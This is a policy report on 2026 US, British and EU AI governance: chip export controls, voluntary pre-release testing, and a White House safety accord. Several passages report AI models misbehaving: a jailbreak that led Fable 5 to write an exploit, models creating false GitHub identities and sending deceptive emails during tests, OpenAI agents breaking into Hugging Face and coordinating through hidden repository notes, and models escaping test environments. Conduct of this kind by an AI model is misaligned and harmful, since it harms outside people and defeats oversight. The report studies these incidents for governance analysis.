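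A limit of 760 H100s is far below what a frontier lab uses. Regulators have often used a training run of 10²⁶ operations as the threshold for frontier models, and 760 H100s running at 40% of their top speed would need more than ten years to complete one. A higher limit would have been easier to evade, because a Chinese customer could have rented just under it from several sites. The rule also adds together the chips in linked data centres that work as one system. It may still miss a customer that rents 700 chips from each of ten unconnected operators and uses them for separate experiments.

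An operator that starts serving a large Chinese customer after the sale must get a licence then, and one that was already doing so has until mid-February 2027 to get one. An operator that ignores this requirement will face restrictions on the new chips it needs to stay competitive.

Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, because the government sees a high risk of diversion there. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sales. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security also warns that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions and stricter chip controls. The rule formally cancels the Diffusion Rule and its worldwide caps, while putting new pressure on the countries where diversion is most likely.

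Operators may struggle to comply. They have to trace their customers' owners, and a Chinese company could rent through a firm that looks independent. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos or products, but a customer could also use the same chips to train a language model, so operators would need a way to tell the two uses apart. Morrison Foerster found that the bureau had made "significant but contestable" statements about whether earlier rentals were legal, so some operators may go to court.

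Beijing has threatened to retaliate, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

### Smuggling and chips that report their location

Export licences do not stop buyers who lie. Nash (2026) reported in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* that in November 2026 federal investigators were looking into whether sellers had unlawfully rerouted chips to China, and that the Commerce Department had restricted seven Asian firms. Prosecutors were examining whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer, had helped smuggle Nvidia products. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

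One proposed remedy for smuggling is to verify roughly where a chip is by timing its replies. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and sends back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes less than 10 milliseconds, the chip must be less than 1,000 kilometres away. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from a chip there would take at least 38 milliseconds to reach a server in Singapore, counting the trip both ways. A smuggler can make a chip look further away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it look closer without copying the key.

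The method would detect chips that had been moved to China, or at least show that they had stopped responding. It would not detect a Chinese company renting a chip in Malaysia, because the chip would be where the licence allowed. The method might also put buyers off. According to Fortune, China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia in 2025 over fears that someone could track the H20 chip or turn it off remotely. A chip can report its location without having an off switch, but a foreign buyer may not trust that it lacks one.

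Congress is close to requiring something of this kind. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, would have given exporters of advanced chips six months to add location checks and required them to report any diversion they learned of. *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026) reported on 9 December that the House's final version of the annual defence bill included this act and two other export bills, and that Congress was on track to pass them within days. Of the other two, the AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act concerns chipmaking equipment.

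In 2025, Nvidia and the White House got a similar measure removed from the defence bill. The new ban would stop the president from offering Beijing or Nvidia licences for Blackwell chips in return for money or trade concessions. It would also free the licensing office from pressure to approve those sales.

### Making American labs qualify for chips

All of these controls concern foreign buyers and users. They affect an American lab when it builds abroad or when officials object to foreigners using its models, as happened to Anthropic in June. A lab buying chips for a site in Ohio doesn't need an export licence or have to make any promises to get them.

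Belfield's proposal would let developers gather large numbers of the newest chips only if they submitted to government oversight. They would have to tell the government about each frontier training run beforehand and eventually submit a risk assessment. They would also have to protect their models, let auditors see how the largest data centres were using their chips, and share safety test results. In time, regulators might decide whether a high-risk model could be released. Belfield also proposes an international agreement that would stop countries without certified regulation from importing the chips.

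Such a scheme would carry a stronger threat than most that a utility or landlord could make. A lab that lost access could keep using its existing chips, but its rivals would soon have more and better ones. The conditions would also apply to every lab that wanted new chips.

The Export Control Reform Act covers exports and transfers abroad, so it does not give the government authority to license domestic sales, such as one from Nvidia to Meta in Texas. A president might try to use the Defense Production Act, which allows the government to allocate scarce materials for national defence. But courts might not accept that act as the basis for a permanent licensing system, and the next president could end it. A secure scheme would need a new statute that defined the chips and quantities it covered, named the licensing agency and gave companies a right to appeal.

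The statute would have to cover more than chip sales. Google designs its own AI chips, so a rule about buying from Nvidia would miss much of its computing. A lab could also rent chips from a cloud company that had qualified, unless the law made the cloud company check its customers. Belfield assumes that better models will keep requiring more computing power. If labs learn to train them with far fewer chips, or spread training across many small sites, governments will learn and prevent less by controlling large purchases.

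Officials could also abuse a licensing power this strong. If the government had controlled Anthropic's chip supply during the Pentagon dispute, officials could have threatened the company's ability to train models at all. Congress could limit that risk by allowing officials to refuse licences only for specified security and safety failures, and letting a company keep buying chips while it appeals, except in an emergency.

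## Government testing of models before release

Congress has not given any agency the power to license AI models, so American officials generally need a company's consent to examine a model before its release. In 2026 the Trump administration set up a voluntary system for getting that consent. During the same months, officials held back or narrowed releases by Anthropic and OpenAI, in one case by legal order.

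### What labs and testers exchange

A lab that agrees to testing lets government staff use its model before most customers can. On 30 June 2026, the day the export controls on Fable 5 ended, Anthropic set out what it would do under such an arrangement. It promised early access to any model that materially advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security. It would also give testers the model's safeguards to try to break, and supply staff and computing power for the testing. It would tell officials quickly about serious misuse and show them its threat reports before publishing them.

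Testing a model before release gives officials time to prepare. If the model can find software flaws that earlier ones missed, agencies and power companies can start fixing their systems before attackers have the same tool.

Government testing gives a lab help that it would struggle to buy. Intelligence agencies know about attack methods that private companies have never seen, so government testers may find dangers that the lab's own staff would miss. A good result also helps the company answer critics. Anthropic reported that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, had tried Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

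Labs also hope for predictable treatment. *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S* (Smillie, 2026) quotes Sam Altman as welcoming government tests provided the process is "understandable, fair and quick".

The main drawback for the lab is delay. If a leading model has about three months before rivals overtake it, as jhallard estimated, a 30-day review uses up a third of that period and a 90-day review uses all of it. The delay can fall almost to zero if government testers work while the lab is still finishing its own checks, so a lab should care a great deal about when the review starts.

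### From 90 days to 30

OpenAI and Anthropic first agreed to federal testing in 2024. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Senx AI's *Daily AI News* (2026), an anonymous digest. The digest also reported that there had been 40 evaluations so far.

The White House then drafted an executive order to extend these arrangements. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* describes a leaked version in which companies could voluntarily give the government access to a model up to 90 days before its wider release. The president was due to sign the order on 21 May in front of the heads of the leading labs. He called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the executives were already flying to Washington.

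*AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) traces the reversal to a call that morning from David Sacks, who had already left his post as the White House's AI adviser. Sacks reportedly passed on industry fears that a voluntary review would turn into a licensing requirement and slow American companies down. Other Trump supporters wanted mandatory testing, which Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies had urged the president to adopt days earlier.

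Opponents of the 90-day window also questioned whether CAISI had enough staff. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, pointed to a recent three-month period in which companies released six models. CAISI could have been reviewing all six at once with 90-day reviews, whereas it would have had about two at a time with 30-day reviews.

Trump signed a revised order on 2 June with a window of up to 30 days. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* credits Sacks with shortening the window and keeping the system voluntary when some officials wanted to make it compulsory. The lobbying firm BGR found the order otherwise substantially the same as earlier drafts (*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026). The clause denying any licensing requirement was already in the version Trump had refused to sign.

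### How the June order works

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, applies to "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) consults other officials and decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their hacking ability. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building will qualify. If it will, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, and then work with officials to choose "trusted partners" that get the model early.

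The partners are meant to include organisations that protect critical infrastructure. A bank or a power company could use the model to find weaknesses in its own software before criminals can. The choice of partners also affects competition, because a company left out has to wait for a better tool that its competitor is already using. Frazier and Rozenshtein support early review but warn that officials could use the selection to favour some companies over others.

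The 30-day period ends at the planned release to these partners, which may come well before the public launch. A lab could give the government 30 days with the model, and then the partners another month before launching it publicly, and still comply with the order.

The threshold covers only "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone design a dangerous biological virus would fall outside it, though CAISI could still test the model under a separate agreement.

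The licensing clause provides only that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. Another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers, and a third prevents companies from using the order to sue the government. The Commerce Department could therefore use export law against Fable 5 ten days later without contradicting the order. In July a White House official told Axios that the order bars mandatory licensing, but it is more accurate to say that the order does not create it.

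### A framework that outsiders cannot read

Agencies finished the detailed framework by the 1 August deadline, according to an official cited in Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. On 4 August the White House presented it to a group that included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. As of 10 September, the White House had not published the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

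The order classifies the hacking tests and the threshold, but not the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the White House saw no need to publicize the framework just because it was unclassified, so its contents are known only from people who attended the meetings.

According to sources cited in Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. It excludes open models, which anyone can download. During the review, the government must keep the model in a high-security environment and log access in detail.

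The sources also said that "employees" would have limited access to the model. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, took this to mean the lab's own staff, in which case a company might have to stop using its best model internally for a month. But the June order required protections against insiders when the government handles a model, so the limit may apply to federal employees instead. Outsiders cannot tell which reading is correct without the text, and the difference could be worth billions of dollars to a lab that relies on its newest model for research.

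Officials have good reason to keep the threshold secret, because a published list of tests would show foreign intelligence services which abilities worry the NSA, and a lab could train its model to score just below the threshold. This does not justify hiding the procedure, since officials could say who receives a model, how long they may keep it and what happens after a bad result without revealing any test questions. Unless those rules are public, outsiders can't check whether a lab did what it agreed to or whether officials treated two labs alike.

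Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported in September that some insiders still did not know how to engage the government, who would review the models or how to define the models the system covered.

### Who joined and who was left out

Nolan reported that the companies at the August meeting agreed to the arrangement. Meta was the most important addition. The May announcement had not included it, though OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI all had testing agreements by then.

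Smaller labs complained that the largest companies had seen rules that could affect everyone. Developers of open models were unsure whether they could submit them, and feared that cautious customers would choose closed models that appeared to have government approval. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that groups on the left and right wanted the White House to publish the framework.

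The exclusion could also help these developers by sparing them a review that may delay their competitors. Which effect is larger depends on whether buyers treat a federal review as a mark of quality, and the system is too new to tell.

Leaving out open models also creates a security gap. Some of the models that most worry Washington are open ones from Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba. A source cited in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", which Chinese labs have no reason to care about.

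Critics of the arrangement disagreed about how to fix it. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, called it a "de facto licensing regime" and objected to government control behind closed doors. Representative Lori Trahan co-sponsored a bill to create more formal oversight run by a civilian agency.

### The releases that officials narrowed

Officials intervened in three releases between April and July 2026, and the evidence for each is of different quality.

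| Release | What the companies or officials have confirmed | What rests on press accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April and May | Anthropic was discussing additional users with the government | The White House opposed adding about 70 companies |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | A Commerce Department directive made Anthropic withdraw both models | The head of Amazon phoned officials before the directive |
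| GPT-5.6, June and July | OpenAI limited the first release at the government's request | Officials approved each early customer and later gave a "green light" |

Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability and given it only to selected organisations. It wanted to expand access to about 120 of them. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* cites an anonymous official who said the White House objected over security and computing capacity. Anthropic replied that computing was "not a constraint" and called its talks with the government collaborative, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). Anthropic did not confirm that officials had asked it to stop.

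The Fable 5 case is much better documented, and it should worry any lab that expects testing to lead to predictable treatment. The US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private groups tried to break the model's safeguards before its launch on 9 June. According to Anthropic, they spent thousands of hours and found no universal jailbreak (a method that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities). Three days after the launch, another part of the US government took the model off the market.

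Officials acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a narrower way around the safeguards. This method led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic then gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, and all of them could do it. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but in *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance*, Bailey (2026) also noted that weaker models, on the market since October 2025, had the same vulnerability, and criticised the government for never officially explaining what triggered its action.

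On 26 June the Commerce Department let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again, and four days later it lifted the restrictions on Fable 5. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model (Axios, 2026, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*). In a letter seen by Reuters, he reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The second condition gives the department almost complete discretion to do so.

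OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June, after showing it to the government for about a month. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) confirms that the government requested the limited release and that OpenAI had "shared" the partners' participation with officials. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that officials had approved each of about 20 companies. OpenAI said this kind of access process should not become the "long-term default".

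CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. The public release came on 9 July, 13 days after the limited one. Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) cited a source who said the government had given OpenAI a green light. A White House official denied this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted". That was legally correct, but OpenAI had just seen the Commerce Department take its main competitor's best models off the market, so it had good reason to treat the request as more than a suggestion.

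### Britain tests by agreement

Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, also needs the labs' consent to test their models. By the end of 2025 it had tested more than 30. It keeps the details of dangerous findings private but publishes some of its methods and results, so outsiders can judge the quality of its work.

The British government has linked this cooperation to other things that labs want. In July 2025 OpenAI signed a non-binding memorandum that covered closer technical work with the institute, the use of AI in public services and possible investment in British data centres. A lab that refused to share its models would not be fined, but ministers might be less helpful when it sought public contracts or a data centre site.

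Britain has less power to pressure American labs than Washington does because it cannot use export controls to stop them from selling models made in the United States, so its testing institute has to be useful to them. It provides labs with skilled testers for free, and its results help them reassure customers outside the United States who may distrust an American agency's verdict.

### The European Code of Practice

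The European Union's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025. It places extra duties on developers of the most capable models, and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs in this group. These developers must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft, and report serious incidents.

The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they comply. A company that signs its safety chapter writes down which risks it will not accept and how it will measure them. It gives the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model around the time of release and normally brings in outside evaluators. The AI Office receives documents by default, whereas CAISI and the British institute mainly work with the model itself. The Commission can also demand access to a model and, if the risk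 is serious enough, restrict or recall it.

Companies that sign the Code face simpler oversight. The Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories follow the Code, while other companies must explain how they meet the same duties and can expect more requests for information. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign any of it, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

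The Act still applies to Meta despite its refusal. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue, which would be about $6 billion based on Meta's 2025 revenue of roughly $200 billion. Meta must also design its own way of proving compliance, without knowing whether the Commission will accept it.

| | United States | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the lab provides | Access to the model | Access to the model | Reports on the model, and access if the Commission demands it |
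| Legal duty to take part | None at federal level | None | The AI Act, although signing the Code is optional |
| Who can stop a release | The Commerce Department, in some cases, through export controls | Not the institute | The Commission |
| Are the rules public? | Only the order | Partly | Yes |

A lab that refuses testing in Europe can estimate the maximum fine in advance, which is 3% of annual revenue, or about 11 days of worldwide sales. In the United States, refusal carries no penalty of its own, but the company may lose goodwill at agencies that control its export licences and contracts. The Commerce Department kept Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market for 18 days, even though the company had cooperated with the testers. Anthropic lost only part of its sales during that time because it could still sell its older models, but it could not have foreseen the loss.

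### Whether testers without a veto can change a model

AI companies have fixed flaws found by government testers even when the testers had no power to order repairs. In 2025 CAISI found two security holes in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user. Together they could have let an attacker take over the session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI reported that it fixed them within one business day. American and British testers also found ways around the safeguards meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping with weapons, and the company said one finding led it to redesign part of the system instead of patching a single fault.

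These repairs are a small burden for the companies compared with the embarrassment of a public attack. When the right response is to delay a launch for months, a tester will find it much harder to persuade the company. There is no public case of CAISI or the British institute securing such a delay through its findings alone.

GPT-5.6 is the closest example. Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with the government, and Quartz (2026) reported that federal reviewers had flagged concerns for the company to resolve. He did not say what the changes were, so outsiders cannot judge whether they made the model safer. The Commerce Secretary also backed CAISI, so OpenAI may have responded to the evidence, to the fear of an order like the one Anthropic received, or to both.

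Anthropic did disclose its change to Fable 5. It trained a new classifier, an automated filter for dangerous requests, which now blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. If Anthropic is right that weaker models could already do everything the technique allowed, customers have more harmless requests blocked in return for very little extra security.

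Giving the testers a veto would make their findings harder to ignore but could make labs more guarded. A company may stop volunteering its doubts about a model if CAISI can pass them straight to officials who impose export controls. Bailey argues that surprise restrictions of this kind prove that collaboration has failed. He proposes a "response ladder" that sets out in advance how the government will respond to each level of risk.

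Anthropic and several partners have proposed a scale that could support such a ladder of responses. It scores a jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can use it and how easily others can find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's technique would score close to zero on the first measure and might have led to a repair deadline instead of a withdrawal. Developers would have a strong interest in low scores, so a body like CAISI would need to do the scoring.

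### What a month of testing misses

A test can prove that a dangerous ability exists, but it cannot prove that one does not. Suppose testers make 3,000 random attempts to break a safeguard and all of them fail. The highest success rate reasonably consistent with that result is the rate *p* at which they would still have had a 5% chance of seeing no success:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.001

If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, a million attempts after launch would succeed about 1,000 times. Testers and attackers both do better than random guessing, and attackers can study the model for months and share what they learn. Fable 5 launched after thousands of hours of testing, and within three days the government had learned of a weakness that Amazon's researchers found in it.

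Testing after release is therefore also necessary. In July 2026, when both models already had outside users, Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its hacking tests of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6. According to Nolan, Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and they included creating false identities on the software site GitHub and sending deceptive emails. The institute had switched off some safeguards and given the models internet access, so ordinary users would probably not see the same behaviour. The tests also caused the kind of harm they were meant to study, and the institute is now building tighter network controls.

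A review just before launch comes too late for some dangers, because a lab may have been using the model internally for months. OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during work on an unreleased model. OpenAI's researchers traced the incident to early May, when agents struggling with security tasks began leaving each other notes in an internal software repository. The agents later used the repository to share partial exploits and divide up the work. A government tester who received the finished model 30 days before launch would have missed all of this.

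The June order would allow earlier contact, since developers can ask about models still under development. But officials reportedly told companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible. Testers then examine the version customers will use and don't have to repeat the work each time the lab changes the model. To cover internal use, a lab would also have to give testers an earlier version before its own staff and agents started relying on it. Examining both versions would require more testers, and the lab would have to trust the government with its most valuable secret for much longer than 30 days.

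## Public promises, investors and reputation

Customers cannot look up how a model did in the government's tests, and as of September the White House had not published the framework for those tests. A bank choosing a model has to go by public signs, such as which companies the president invites to lunch, which ones his officials attack and what each company has promised. This makes official approval valuable, which gave the White House something to offer the six companies that signed a safety accord in September 2026.

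### What approval is worth to a company

In the summer of 2026, officials had Anthropic and OpenAI restrict access to new models, as Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks describe in *AISN #77* (2026). Customers who saw this may prefer a supplier on good terms with the government, even if they have no view on AI safety. An insurer that covers a business against damage by AI agents cannot inspect the model itself, so it would probably charge less if a government tester or an outside auditor had inspected it.

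A small change in official attitudes can matter a great deal to investors. If a hostile statement from the White House cut 1% from the value of a company worth $1 trillion, shareholders would lose $10 billion, which is 50 times the most that Anthropic could have earned from its Pentagon agreement. A company preparing to sell shares to the public, as Anthropic was in the autumn of 2026, has particular reason to avoid such a statement. But a company with enough cash can wait for a better moment to sell shares, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, noted that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand. Anthropic's high valuation after the disputes earlier that year also suggests that investors may care less about official disapproval than the 1% example implies.

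Researchers who can choose between labs may also care about a lab's reputation for safety. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in early September, saying that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". A company that lawmakers trust is also less likely to face a strict law.

Officials can easily give a lab public approval and withdraw it at any time, so they keep more influence than they would after granting a construction permit. But they have to be selective, because if they praise every lab, customers and investors learn nothing from the praise, and no lab has to do anything to earn it.

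### The accord of 29 September 2026

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the accord at the White House. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Press accounts use two titles for the document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The text fills one page, and the signatures are on another.

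Companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and should stop models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
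3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

Suppose an AI agent gets onto the internet during a test. The first layer's monitoring should detect it. If it does not, the internal team should find out why, and the outside auditor should test the fix. If managers leave the flaw unfixed because a launch is near, the board committee should hear about it from someone else. The example is realistic because Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed cases in which their models got out of test environments.

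The accord sets no deadline for hiring an auditor and no penalty for failing to. Mascellino's account mentions no duty to publish the auditor's findings or to hold back a model while the company fixes a serious problem. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which could fill some of these gaps.

Even so, most of the labs would have to change a lot to comply with the accord. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' written safety policies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a paper for SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management. A score of 0% means the policy did not mention the practice.

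| Lab | Internal audit | Outside audit | Board committee on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25% | 75% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 50% | 90% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 10% | 10% or less |
| Meta | 0% | 10% | 10% or less |
| xAI | 10% | 10% | 10% or less |

These scores are based on documents from 2025, and a lab may do more than it writes down. Anthropic's 75% also overstates the strength of its audits, because the company limited them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". An auditor would therefore check whether Anthropic had followed its own procedures. The accord's third layer goes further and covers whether the controls work.

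### "Morally binding"

Trump called the accord "morally binding". The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon* quotes him as also calling it "almost like a constitution, in a way". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that he argued outsiders would struggle to examine such complex models and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Zuckerberg told reporters the accord was "a start". The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but committed to them regardless.

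The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, broadly approved of the framework. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) called it "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but added that other questions about governing frontier AI remained unanswered.

Safety advocates objected that a moral duty is not enforceable. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between labs would reduce the risks. Representative Ro Khanna welcomed the independent auditors but wanted them to report to a federal agency, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Reporting to an agency would fix one of the accord's main weaknesses, because an auditor who reports only to the company's board cannot warn anyone else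 if the board does nothing.

David Sacks replied that existing laws would punish companies that neglect security, and the advocates answered that those laws apply only after the damage. Both are partly right. The prospect of paying for a data breach can make a company careful beforehand, but that deterrent is much weaker for a catastrophe. No company could pay for all the damage, so companies have less reason to spend money on preventing it.

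The timing helps explain why the terms were mild. A Reuters/Ipsos poll published a week earlier found that three-quarters of Americans thought AI companies had not done enough to prevent major damage, and the midterm elections were five weeks away. Trump gained an agreement he could show to voters. The companies faced little immediate threat of a federal law, since Trump opposed one and Congress was deadlocked. In the economic models of voluntary agreements, a company concedes little when a law is unlikely, and that is roughly what happened. State laws were a more serious threat, and California had passed one on audit standards that same month.

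### What companies did with the promises of 2023

Five of the six signatories had made similar promises to President Biden. The first seven companies signed the White House commitments in July 2023, eight more followed in September and Apple joined in July 2024. There were eight commitments:

- test models with simulated attacks, by both staff and outsiders
- share information about risks with other companies and governments
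- protect model weights
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- help people recognise AI-generated audio and images
- report publicly on what models can do and where they fail
- research risks to society
- use AI on major problems such as climate change and disease

The companies intended their voluntary commitments to last until regulations covered "substantially the same issues", according to the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The commitments remained in place after Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, because they were not a legal order that he could revoke.

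Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tested how well the companies kept their word. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. A company earned a point only if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed it had met the indicator. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

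| Score | Companies |
|---|---|
| 83% | OpenAI |
| 80% | Anthropic |
| 77% | Google |
| 73% | Microsoft |
| 67% | Amazon, Meta |
| 50–53% | IBM, Nvidia, Salesforce |
| 43% | Cohere |
| 37% | Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| 13% | Apple |

The companies' average score was 53%. They did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, which is impossible if eleven companies scored zero and none scored above two-thirds.) They did next worst on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, where the average was 34%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with governments, which is one part of a broader commitment. They earned it through their agreements with federal testers.

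Some of the high scores mean little. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated audio and images, but half of them had nothing to mark because their models produced neither. All sixteen reported their models' capabilities, which a company would do anyway to attract customers. Wang and colleagues could not show how much the commitments had changed companies' behavior, because nobody recorded what each company was doing beforehand.

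The low scores are also ambiguous. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish evidence. A lab with excellent security might score zero because it does not want to describe its defences to thieves. Still, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft each disclosed enough about weight security to earn two of the three points, so secrecy probably does not fully explain the eleven zeros.

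### From Seoul to the summer of 2026

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies made more specific promises. In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* (2024), they agreed to decide which risks were intolerable and to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. In extreme cases, they would "not ... develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their own limits. Twenty companies signed, but eight of them had not published a framework by late 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). These included Mistral in France and the Chinese companies Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI.

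The published frameworks gave companies a lot of discretion. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks against 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the labs could have promised much more just by copying one another. Many policies used phrases such as "may consider" for the most important decisions, including whether to pause development.

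Several companies have since weakened the promise to stop. The policy Anthropic published in February 2026 no longer commits it to pausing unilaterally. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), released in July, found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped such pledges, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

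The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, had seven experts grade nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company scored above a D+ in the category for preventing AI from threatening humanity's survival.

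The institute publishes the index partly to put pressure on companies through their reputations, so changes in the grades are a rough test of whether that pressure works. Of the eight companies also graded in December 2025, one improved, three stayed level and four fell. There is little sign in these grades that public criticism made the companies safer, though seven months is a short time and the experts' standards may have risen as models became more capable.

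### Disclosure and conduct

Scorecards mostly measure what companies publish, which can differ from what they do. xAI committed in its policy to sharing the results of its safety tests, but Stelling and colleagues found that it released Grok 4 without the usual report. Wang and colleagues gave Meta a point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some sexual exploitation.

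A company can therefore improve a bad score by hiring a better writer. If a new security team costs $50 million and a detailed description of the existing one costs $50,000, a company that cares only about the score will choose the description. Scorecards can also penalise candour, because critics can more easily catch a lab breaking its limits if it has stated them precisely. An auditor with access to the company's systems could check whether its conduct is as good as its description, which is why the third layer of the accord matters more than the others.

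An audit helps customers only if they can believe the report. None of the twelve companies in the SaferAI study had promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference. If a lab chooses the auditor, pays the fee and decides what to release, it may publish a favourable summary that leaves out the worst finding.

### Where a promise gains legal force

A broken promise can lead to a lawsuit if someone relied on it when buying something, most clearly when they bought shares. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the company's registration statement contains an important falsehood or misleading omission. They do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. If a lab told investors that an independent auditor tested its controls every year when none ever had, shareholders could have a claim once the truth came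 out and the share price fell.

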